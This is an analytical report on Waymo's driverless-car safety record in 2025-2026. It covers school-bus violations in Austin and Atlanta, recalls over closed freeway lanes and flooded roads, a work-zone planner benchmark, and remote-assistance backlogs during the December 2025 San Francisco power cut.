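Counts in news reports of how many times Waymo cars illegally passed school buses in Austin range from 12 to 25, mostly because the counts end on different dates. The school district supplied nearly all the figures, and its later totals appear in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* and The Texas Tribune (2026).

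| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 citations | Cases that Waymo linked to the defect, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Waymo's filing with NHTSA |
| 19 violations | Austin, start of the school year to 14 November 2025 | Austin ISD |
| 20 citations | Austin, to 1 December 2025 | CBS News |
| 24 violations | Austin, to mid-January 2026 | School Transportation News |
| 25 tickets | Austin, to 9 March 2026 | The Texas Tribune |
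| 6 violations | Atlanta, to early December 2025 | CBS News |
| 9 violations | Atlanta, May 2025 to late January 2026 | Blad |

The Austin figures are consistent. FOX 7 Austin lists four violations after the twentieth citation, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brings the total to 24. The NTSB's case of 14 January makes 25. If the district also issued a ticket for 25 March, the total is 26.

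At least seven of the district's 19 violations are missing from Waymo's 12. The district's videos start on 19 August, the first day of school, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The faulty release is dated a day later, and most cars didn't have it until about a month after the videos start. Atlanta's count goes back to May. Waymo's filing refers to "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that its cars also did this before the increase. The defect in the safety recall probably made an existing problem worse, and fixing it could not be expected to remove the problem altogether.

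The dates also weaken one of the district's arguments. In its November letter, the district complained that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place, and concluded that the updates were not working. But the last of the 19 was on 14 November and the rollout ended on the 17th, so some or all of those five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo's assurance was premature, but the five violations do not show that the updates failed. The violations in December and January are much better evidence of that, because every affected car had the update by then.

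Austin's high total does not mean Waymo's cars behave worse there than elsewhere. The district has had cameras on all its buses since 2016. Software picks out possible violations, a contractor's staff review the clips, and the district's police decide which violations warrant citations. A city without such a system would miss most of these incidents.

### NHTSA's query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo finished the repair on 17 November 2025, and "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after that date, according to the agency's opening document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA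 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

NHTSA has not concluded that the repair failed. If it does, it could demand a new or wider safety recall.

The statement about a majority is hard to reconcile with the public counts. Of the 25 or 26 known Austin incidents, 19 happened before the repair was complete. NHTSA must therefore be counting incidents that the school district's figures leave out, or leaving out some that they include. It may have learned of more from Waymo, since in December 2025 it asked the company for every alleged case in the country. Bot Mutiny reports that the opening document lists eight citations from Austin but that the total is confidential, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

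Even if the claim is correct, the cars may have improved after the repair. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, whereas nearly a year passed between the repair and the query. The fleet also drove more, going from about two million miles a week in October 2025 to more than four million by February 2026. If Waymo's cars met five times as many stopped school buses after the repair as before it, and slightly more than half of the incidents happened after it, the rate of incidents per bus would have fallen by almost 80%.

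Violations in Austin appear to have declined, though slowly. The district counted about 1.5 a week up to mid-November. At least five more followed in the eight weeks to mid-January, which included the winter holidays. Public reports show only one in the next ten weeks, on 25 March. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

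That last claim covers a period that includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. It also counts only citations, which require someone to record the violation and act on it. Waymo's filing describes a car that drove past an extended stop arm on 22 September 2025 and was not cited. Counting incidents from the cars' logs would be more informative than counting citations.

### The comparison with human drivers

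Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". Human drivers set a low standard. FOX 7 Austin reported that between August 2025 and mid-January 2026, the Austin district issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles that passed its buses. Waymo's 24 violations seem few by comparison, as Pickford acknowledged.

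But the totals cannot settle the question, because human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo's cars. The fair measure is a rate:

violation rate = illegal passings ÷ encounters with a stopped school bus

Waymo's cars committed about one in every 290 of the violations. If they also made up one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they broke the rule at the same rate as everyone else. If they made up one in 1,000, their rate was more than three times as high, and if they made up one in 100, it was only about a third as high. The published figures do not show which share is closest to the truth. They also do not provide a direct test of Peña's claim, because most of the 24 violations came before the updates he was praising.

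Five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, which illustrates how common the offence is but does not give a rate either. Nobody has published how many drivers stop properly for Austin's buses. The district could estimate this from its own videos by counting the vehicles that stopped as well as those that passed.

Peña has said that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States, Blad reports, which allows a rough estimate of their violation rate. If the number were 3,000, the 1.5 violations a week in Austin alone would mean a rate of at least one violation per 2,000 encounters in autumn 2025. But Peña made the statement in January, when the fleet was larger, and he did not say whether "encounters" includes buses with their signals off. Excluding those buses would raise the rate.

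Pickford made a different comparison. He told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the drivers cited in the first half of the school year did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo received two dozen. Chance could produce most of this difference. If 7,000 violations fell at random on half a million drivers, only about 1.4% of drivers would receive one in that period, so nearly 99% of those cited would avoid a second even if the first had not changed how they drove. Waymo, by contrast, is the registered owner of a whole fleet, and its cars meet far more school buses than any one person does.

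A better version of Pickford's argument starts from the fact that Waymo's cars run the same software. A fault in one car is therefore likely to be in all of them, and the company can correct it everywhere at once, which is impossible with human drivers. It is reasonable to expect a fleet to stop making a mistake soon after its owner identifies the cause. Waymo did not meet that expectation, because its cars were still committing violations in December and January.

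Waymo's remaining defence is that nobody was hurt. In its filing, the company argues that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which is a fair point, since a distracted human driver may not. Waymo also cites twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that figure covers all its driving and is little evidence of how safe the cars are when a child steps out from behind a bus. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that children were visible in seven of 22 Austin recordings. The district's letter describes one case in which a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

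About 35 known passings without a collision in the two cities are too few to establish that the practice is safe. By a standard rule of thumb, if something has not happened in 35 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 35, or about 9%. The real risk is surely far lower, but this record cannot show how low. Sensors also cannot see through a bus, and a car that reacts well can still hit someone who appears suddenly. In Santa Monica, for example, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV, a collision NHTSA is investigating.

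In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's side of the comparison lacks this number.

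## Closed freeways and flooded roads: two safety recalls in 2026

Unlike a school bus, which has lights and a stop arm with fixed meanings, flood water comes with no signal, and sometimes only a row of cones marks a closed freeway lane. In 2026 Waymo issued safety recall 26E026 after a car drove into a flooded road, and 26E035 after cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Both times the company first limited where and when its cars could drive, but the cars later had the same kind of problem again.

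### Cones instead of lane lines

Crashes in American work zones killed 898 people in 2023, when humans drove practically every vehicle on the road, so these places are hard for people too. Driverless cars face extra difficulties. Road crews mark temporary lanes with cones and barrels, often across painted lines that are still visible, while the car's map still shows the old layout. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that sudden road changes can make the map differ from what the sensors detect, and the car must then interpret displaced cones and temporary barriers. Workers may also direct traffic by hand, which is another difficulty. Infobae reports that transport unions and road workers' associations have warned about driverless cars near maintenance crews, because workers and drivers usually prevent accidents by seeing each other.

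Traffic cones are hard for driverless cars to handle because a row of them is mostly empty space. On a freeway, the gap between two cones can be several car lengths, which is wide enough to drive through. Software that checked only for obstacles would treat the gap as a clear path. A driver has to understand that the cones mean not to cross the row.

### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), amended on 2 July, Waymo describes 13 events in which its cars entered freeway work zones. The recall covers all 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system that could drive on freeways without a human.

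The first six events happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into work zones planned in advance. On 20 April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to review the events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

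On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking the closure of the lane next to them and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. The next day, the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the causes. It based the decision on "these and other events", so there may have been more than 13.

In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride that month from San Mateo to San Francisco. He said that as the lanes merged, the car sped up past construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance. The police chased it, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. One frightened passenger's memory is weak evidence of the car's exact speed, but Waymo also describes the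 defect as driving "at speed" through construction zones.

Twelve of the 13 events fell on two days, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Waymo does not state whether the five cars in April passed the same ramp, or whether the seven in May drove through the same row of cones, but the dates make it likely that several cars made the same mistake at each of a few closures. The number of events would then overstate how many different closures the cars mishandled. It is also unclear why the first car's mistake did not prevent the others, since a fleet with a shared map and a data connection could, in principle, be alerted to a closed lane within minutes.

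### The two causes

Waymo blames the defect on "inappropriately prioritizing" the need to avoid other dangers on the freeway, "and/or" on a failure to recognise the work zone. These are different faults, since a car with the wrong priorities may recognise the work zone and still enter it if its planning system rates something else as more dangerous.

The six Phoenix events fit the first fault, since Waymo attributes them all to unrecognised signs. A ramp-closure sign is a structured cue, so these cars failed at what should be one of the easier parts of a work zone. Both faults played a part in the Bay Area, but the "and/or" leaves unclear how many of the seven cars had each one, and Waymo does not say what the other hazards were. Koopman suggests in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that a car might drive on the closed part of the road to get around backed-up traffic. Slade's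 account of merging lanes and cars "all over the place" is compatible with that.

The second fault resembles the one behind the 2025 school bus safety recall, in which clearing the way for a bus ranked above staying stopped for it, but is harder to repair. A fixed ranking works for school buses because a car has no good reason to pass one while children board. On a freeway, there are a few good reasons to drive through a row of cones. For example, a sensible human driver would move into an empty closed lane if a lorry were about to hit the car from behind. The word "inappropriately" seems to allow for such cases. The planning system therefore has to weigh the dangers against each other, and it can only do so properly if it treats the closed lane as a place where people may be standing.

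### Work zones in a simulator

ROADWork is a collection of dashcam videos of people driving through work zones across the United States, and one of the main resources for studying how software handles such zones. Its 2026 successor, ROADWork4D, turns the videos into scenes for a driving simulator. Ghosh and colleagues used it for the planning test in which software that was given every object's position still scored below 60 out of 100.

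A video from one camera does not show how large or how far away anything is. To work this out, the researchers matched the frames to Google Street View pictures, whose positions are known, and reconstructed each scene from both. From 4,375 videos they recovered 4,244 scenes in 17 cities, or about 35 hours of driving. They then replayed each human driver's route in the simulator as though a planner had chosen it. For the planning test they kept only the 2,201 scenes in which that route scored above 90, so every scene in the test has at least one good route.

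In this closed-loop test, the planner's choices determined where the simulated car went next. The planners that learn from data had trained on a million scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of mostly ordinary city driving, but not on these work zones. In the results below, other road users follow their recorded paths.

| Planner | How it chooses a path | Score (strict marking) | Collision rate | Score (lenient marking) |
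|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 22.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 30.9 |
| Pluto, learned version | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 43.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 53.0 | 2.2% | 57.4 |
| Pluto, hybrid version | Learned, with a rule-based safety check | 57.5 | 4.7% | 68.8 |

The learned planners failed in different ways. PlanTF rarely hit anything but made little progress. The Diffusion Planner drove aggressively and crashed in about half of the scenes. The planner that used only hand-written rules was over-cautious but still scored at least 20 points higher than each of the three learned planners.

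The difference between strict and lenient marking matters most for closed lanes. Under strict marking, the simulator permitted only the stretches of lane that the human driver had used as road. Under lenient marking, it permitted any lane on the map. The hybrid version of Pluto strayed outside the permitted area in 17.8% of scenes under the strict rule and in 1.2% under the lenient one. So in roughly one scene in six, it stayed on the mapped road but left the route that the human had taken through the work zone. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the centre lines of the mapped lanes, which are part of Pluto's input, cause this. These lines help in normal traffic, where following the middle of the lane is nearly always right, but mislead the planner when cones send traffic elsewhere.

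Strict marking probably overstates the problem, because a planner could lose points for using an open lane that the human driver did not take. Waymo's planner is a different and far more developed product, so readers cannot infer its failure rate from this table.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the unusual layouts and expect learned planners to improve with more work zones in their training data. That is plausible for software trained on hardly any. The results also suggest that more data is not the only way to improve, since the rule-based planner did much better than the learned ones without training on any work zones.

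### The June remedy and the November closures

Waymo's repair addressed both causes. In an early version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, the company promised only unspecified software improvements and "additional operational protocols". In the amended version of 2 July, it listed what it had done. The new software recognised freeway work zones better and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever the ADS detected that it might be inside a work zone, and improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistance do more for cars that still entered them.

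The company began installing the software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says cars returned to freeways in July, perhaps because the return was gradual.

The problem had returned by autumn. Infobae reports that 11 Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October onwards. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day Waymo changed its ODD to keep its cars away from more closures, but on 9 November three more cars drove through areas that crews had coned off.

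On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV also pointed to a Waymo car that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. It stressed that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day but kept testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

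Waymo filed a new safety recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November. It attributed the events to unusual circumstances, reported no collisions or injuries, and was still working on a remedy, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times). This recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

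The June repair may have helped, but it did not remove the defect, because in November Waymo's cars made the same kind of mistake that the new software was meant to prevent. The counts from before and after the repair are hard to compare. There were 11 entries in the six weeks before the ban, about as many as the 13 in the five weeks from 11 April to 18 May. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, had a larger fleet in the autumn, and has not published how many work zones its cars passed correctly in either period.

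### The flooded road in San Antonio

The flood case began on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* identifies the location as San Antonio, Texas. The water was impassable. The ADS detected that it might be too deep to cross, but slowed the car and kept driving.

Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on higher-speed roads, its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that they may be unable to cross. According to the report, this defect could lead to a loss of control. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the ADS.

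The filing does not explain why the defect affects only faster roads. One possible reason is that a car that stops in a 40 mph lane could be hit from behind. Another is that braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 40 mph needs nearly twice as far to stop as one at 30 mph and has to judge the water from further away.

### Why depth is hard to judge

Water seen from a car mostly reflects its surroundings. By the standard equations for reflection, still water reflects about 2% of the light when seen from directly above, but roughly two-thirds when a camera 1.75 metres above the surface looks at water 27 metres ahead, which is about the braking distance at 40 mph. The camera therefore records mainly sky and buildings, with little light from the road underneath. Mud in the water blocks that remaining light. Waves make the reflection less perfect, but they do not reveal the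 road either.

Lidar has a related weakness, because calm water reflects most of a laser pulse away from the car and the sensor receives little or nothing back. The resulting gap in the data may reveal the water but not its depth. Muddy or choppy water can reflect some of the pulse back to the sensor, and its surface may then look like a flat road. The infrared light that car lidars use also fades quickly in water, so a pulse that enters it rarely returns from the road below.

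A stored map that records the height of the road could help a car estimate how deep the water is. If the road slopes down at 3% and the car can locate the water's edge, the water ten metres beyond that edge should be about 30 centimetres deep, enough to float many cars. The estimate fails if the flood has washed away part of the road, because a map made beforehand would not show the damage.

Human drivers cannot see the bottom either. They judge depth by how high the water reaches on a kerb or another car's wheels, or they remember that the underpass always floods. The usual safety advice is to turn around if in doubt. The car in San Antonio did not need to know the depth, because its perception system had already detected that the water might be impassable, which is reason enough to stop on an unfamiliar flooded road. Measuring depth better would mainly help cars avoid the opposite error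 of stopping for water they could safely cross.

### Interim limits and the return of the floods

On the day of the event, Waymo changed the ODD to exclude more of the conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. In a statement quoted by Traffic Technology Today, the company described this as refining its operations during intense rain and limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days after the event.

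These measures changed where and when the cars drove, but not how they responded to water. Waymo called them an interim remedy and wrote that it was developing the final one. On 11 May, NHTSA replied in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and had to describe one in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have published a final remedy. Engadget mentions a software update that addressed the issue, but the only changes in the May filing are the limits on weather and roads.

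Despite those limits, Waymo's cars were soon driving on flooded roads. The company suspended service in six cities for this reason after storms in the second half of May, as Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports. In Atlanta, footage showed one car standing in water almost up to its headlights.

Floods in San Francisco on 18 November caused the reverse problem. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that water coming out of manholes had flooded two lanes, and a Waymo car stopped in front of it, blocking one of the few lanes still usable. Engadget describes another car that stopped in a flooded crosswalk, forcing drivers to go around it, and one that stood in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. Waymo paused its service in the city at about 11 a.m.

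There is little evidence that Waymo overcorrected after San Antonio. The defect in the safety recall concerned only faster roads, so the cars may always have stopped for water on city streets. Stopping in a passable lane was also a safer error than driving into deep water, where a car can lose control with passengers inside. But stopping delays people, and the delay can become dangerous if an ambulance is waiting behind the car.

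### Where the failures arose

The events differ in what the cars had worked out before they went wrong.

| Event | What the ADS had worked out | Where the failure arose |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April | It had not recognised the closure | Not seeing the signs, or misjudging their meaning |
| Bay Area cones, May | It had recognised the work zone in some cases, perhaps, but not in others | Misjudging the meaning, or choosing the wrong action |
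| San Antonio flood, April | The water might be impassable | Choosing the wrong action |
| Oak Street flood, November | Probably that water lay ahead | Choosing where to stop, or misjudging which lane was passable |

The Phoenix entry remains uncertain because "did not recognize" could mean that the cameras missed the signs, or that the ADS detected them but did not connect them with the ramp. Each problem would need a different remedy. None of the public accounts reveals whether the cars in the first three rows requested remote assistance, so a failure to get help may also have contributed.

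Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, argues in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway but often "can't understand context". That describes the cars that drove between cones well, but it is less true of San Antonio, where the ADS had the one piece of context it needed and did too little in response. Including the school bus case, Waymo had three safety recalls in about six months. In all three, at least some of the cars had apparently detected the hazard, or at least begun to respond to it, and then gave priority to something else, so more capable cameras would not have prevented those failures.

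### Limiting where the cars drive

Whether a narrower ODD counts as handling floods and closures depends on whether the ADS or the staff who run the fleet are being judged. Under the SAE standard, the maker of a Level 4 system can exclude heavy rain or freeways from its ODD. Human drivers also stay at home in a storm, and most people would call that good judgement. In a robotaxi fleet, though, the staff who watch the forecast and edit the map largely make that judgement, and the ADS itself has become no better at dealing with water.

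A simple product separates the two kinds of improvement:

mishandled situations = encounters × share of encounters that the car mishandles

A limit on the ODD reduces how often cars meet a hazard, and better software reduces how often they mishandle it. In an invented example, a fleet meets 1,000 flooded roads a year and mishandles 5% of them, or 50. A limit that avoids nine in ten of the roads cuts that number to 5, while software that halves the error rate cuts it only to 25. A limit can therefore be the better first response, especially since Waymo could impose one on the day of the San Antonio event but needed about a month after the Bay Area events to begin installing new freeway software. The limit's weakness is that errors still grow with the fleet. Ten times as many cars under the same limit would again mishandle 50 flooded roads a year.

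A partial limit also depends on knowing where the trouble will be. Planned roadworks are scheduled and heavy rain is forecast, but crews sometimes close lanes at short notice, and a forecast would rarely identify a spot as specific as the manholes on Oak Street. Waymo's record with partial limits in 2026 is poor. Its cars entered work zones in the Bay Area four weeks after the company began its freeway restrictions in April, drove into flood water in Atlanta about a month after the weather limits, and entered closed lanes again three days after the change of 6 November. Koopman counts the freeway case as the third quick fix by Waymo to fail. The outcomes support his criticism, but nobody has published how many floods and closures the limits helped cars avoid, so the limits may have prevented far more incidents than they missed.

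A partial limit keeps the car out of only some of the situations it is meant to avoid. The car therefore still has to recognise when it is somewhere it should not be and reach a minimal risk condition, preferably without blocking the only open lane.

A complete limit on freeway driving avoids this weakness, because a driverless car that never uses freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. The suspension of 11 November achieved that immediately, but it meant giving up freeway service. Koopman told The New York Times, in remarks that WPXI repeats, that freeways matter because robotaxis need to reach airports, which he considers a huge part of the business's potential value.

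The California DMV will consider lifting the freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo could not meet this condition by showing only that its cars had avoided such situations.

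## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to follow the rule for dark signals, and they crossed thousands of junctions with dark signals that day. But many cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic while they waited for a remote worker to confirm that they could go, because too many cars had sent requests at once.

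### The rule for a dark signal

When a junction's traffic lights lose power, it becomes an all-way stop, which Jacobs calls the standard procedure in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Every driver stops, and the first to stop goes first. If two drivers arrive together, the one on the left lets the one on the right go first.

The rule is simple, but drivers have to agree on whose turn it is. That is easy at a small crossing with one car on each side. Where two wide streets meet, eight or more cars may stop at nearly the same time, and nobody can be sure who was first. People settle it by making eye contact, waving, or rolling forward to see whether the others hold back. A car that waits for the junction to clear completely may wait a very long time, while one that pushes in may be hit by a driver who has not noticed that the signal is out.

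Pedestrians add to the difficulty because they don't take turns. A passenger quoted in The Drive's *Waymos Just Gave Up* said many people were crossing in front of his car and he believed it "just didn't know what to do". He waited several minutes, phoned customer support, then got out and walked. His explanation is a guess, and the car may have been waiting for remote assistance to respond.

### How the day went

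The outage affected more than 130,000 electricity customers. Its timeline comes mainly from three sources. The first is Waymo's (2026) answers to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid rides in driverless cars. The second is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), in which the city's transport agency (SFMTA) compiled its own records. The third is a story by the San Francisco Chronicle, which obtained the mayor's text messages to Waymo. It appears in Mass Transit as *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

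| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights fail | Waymo |
| 2:18 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own depots and other facilities are losing power | Waymo |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level | Waymo |
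| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's co-chief executive texts the mayor that all cars have pulled over or are heading back | Mass Transit |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out | Waymo |

Waymo says that for about five hours its cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic signals. It does not explain what changed at 5 p.m. Possible causes include nightfall, since the sun had set a few minutes earlier, and heavier traffic on the last Saturday evening before Christmas.

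The worst period for the city came after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new bookings, but cars already on the street still had to park or drive back to a depot, often through the same dark junctions.

### How many cars blocked traffic

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes where the car cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and Waymo's staff or first responders had to retrieve it after the rest.

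Some later accounts confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. But a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once.

The count of 1,593 stops also overstates the number of blocked roads. Waymo points out that it includes ordinary delays, such as waits behind stationary vehicles, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, so a stop of just over two minutes counts the same as one of 40 minutes.

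The city's count, by contrast, is too low. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked the city's buses or trams, in one case for 41 minutes, and others blocked emergency vehicles. SFMTA considers these figures a large undercount because its staff were busy keeping services running and reported many cases only by word of mouth. The number of Waymo cars that blocked traffic is unknown, but it was probably well above 42 and well below 829.

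### Waymo's explanation

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, gave the company's account of why its cars had stopped. The cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but "may occasionally request a confirmation check" from remote assistance. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and then a backlog. A car that requests a check waits in place until an agent answers, so the delays left cars standing at junctions.

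The check makes sense when a single light fails. A signal can look dark because a lorry hides it or the sun is behind it, and a car that then treated the junction as a four-way stop could drive through a red light. A human can often tell at a glance whether the signal is really off. Waymo introduced the check early in its service, out of what it calls an abundance of caution, and says it worked in smaller outages.

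Waymo also says that its cars "successfully traversed more than 7,000 dark signals" that Saturday. The figure must count crossings, since San Francisco has far fewer than 7,000 junctions with traffic lights. It is good evidence that the cars could apply the rule, but it is not a success rate. Waymo does not say whether the 7,000 include crossings made only after a long wait, or how many needed a human's approval.

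According to Waymo, most of the cars that stalled at dark signals had detected and correctly interpreted the signals, but had requested help that did not arrive in time.

### A queue with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can build up. Suppose that 800 cars are driving in a blackout, that each meets a dark signal every 3 minutes, and that a car requests help at 10% of those signals.

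requests per minute = 800 ÷ 3 × 0.10 ≈ 27

Suppose also that 20 agents are on duty and each takes a minute to handle a request. Together they clear 20 requests a minute, so the backlog at first grows by about 7 cars a minute.

The queue eventually stops growing, because a car that is waiting cannot meet another dark signal. After an hour or two, 200 cars, a quarter of the fleet, are waiting at any moment. The other 600 send only 20 requests a minute, so the agents can keep pace, but each new request takes about 10 minutes to resolve.

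The result depends heavily on how often the cars request help. If they did so at 7% of the dark signals instead of 10%, they would send about 19 requests a minute, and there would hardly be a queue. A modest improvement in the cars' confidence could therefore shorten the queue as much as hiring many more agents.

The real cars met dark signals much less often than the hypothetical ones, which would cross 16,000 in an hour. Waymo's cars made 7,000 crossings between noon and 11 p.m., or about 11 a minute on average. If each answer took a minute, 70 or so agents, the number on duty two months later, could have confirmed every crossing. So either the requests were much more bunched together than the average suggests, or each took several minutes, or agents were also busy with other questions and other cities. Waymo has published nothing that would show which explanation is right. At a hearing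 of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026, it declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA.

Emergency dispatchers trying to report the problem also faced long waits on Waymo's hotline for first responders. They called 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests from its cars. This is plausible because the staff that Waymo counts as remote assistance include the team that coordinates with emergency services.

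SFMTA reports that dispatchers had trouble with the hotline months before the power cut. On 8 June 2025, when the city had also activated its emergency centre, they called it five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

### One cause, many confused cars

Remote assistance works well when cars need help at different times and for different reasons. Suppose that on an ordinary day each of the 800 invented cars asks for help once every four hours. The agents then receive about three requests a minute and can answer 20 a minute. If the requests are independent, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random arrivals, implies that more than 20 will arrive in the same minute less than once in 10,000 years. A manager who looked only at ordinary days might conclude that 20 agents were too many.

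During a power cut, driverless cars no longer fail independently of one another. The cars share their software, so a junction that makes one hesitate is likely to make the next one hesitate too, and the power cut creates hundreds of such junctions at once. Engineers call this correlated failure. Data from ordinary days are almost useless for estimating how bad it can get.

Hiring agents in proportion to the fleet does not solve the problem. With 8,000 cars and 200 agents, the hypothetical blackout would leave 2,000 cars waiting on the same streets instead of 200. This supports SFMTA's request that the state require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size.

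A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School notes that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a jam may require moving particular cars first. An agent who handles one car's request at a time may not see which cars those are.

Events other than blackouts can also affect much of a fleet at once. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Floods in November 2026 stopped several more in the city. Neither event involved dark traffic signals, so neither shows whether Waymo's fixes for power cuts work.

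An earthquake would be a harder test, since it could damage roads and phone networks as well as the power supply. Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report, that if a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, says in the same report that the government should ensure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would have helped in December, but they would be of little use if the cars lost their connection to them.

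### Is stopping safer than guessing?

Waymo's defence is that a car unsure about a junction should wait. This is hard to dispute for one car at one junction, because waiting a minute only delays the drivers behind, whereas a wrong guess could put the car in the path of a driver who has not stopped.

The argument for stopping weakens as more cars stop. Each stopped car narrows the road, hides part of the junction from other drivers and makes them more likely to swerve around the car, with no working traffic lights to control them. A car that blocks an ambulance may also harm someone far from the junction. A car's own risk calculation is unlikely to include these dangers, because they depend on how many other cars have stopped and who needs to get past.

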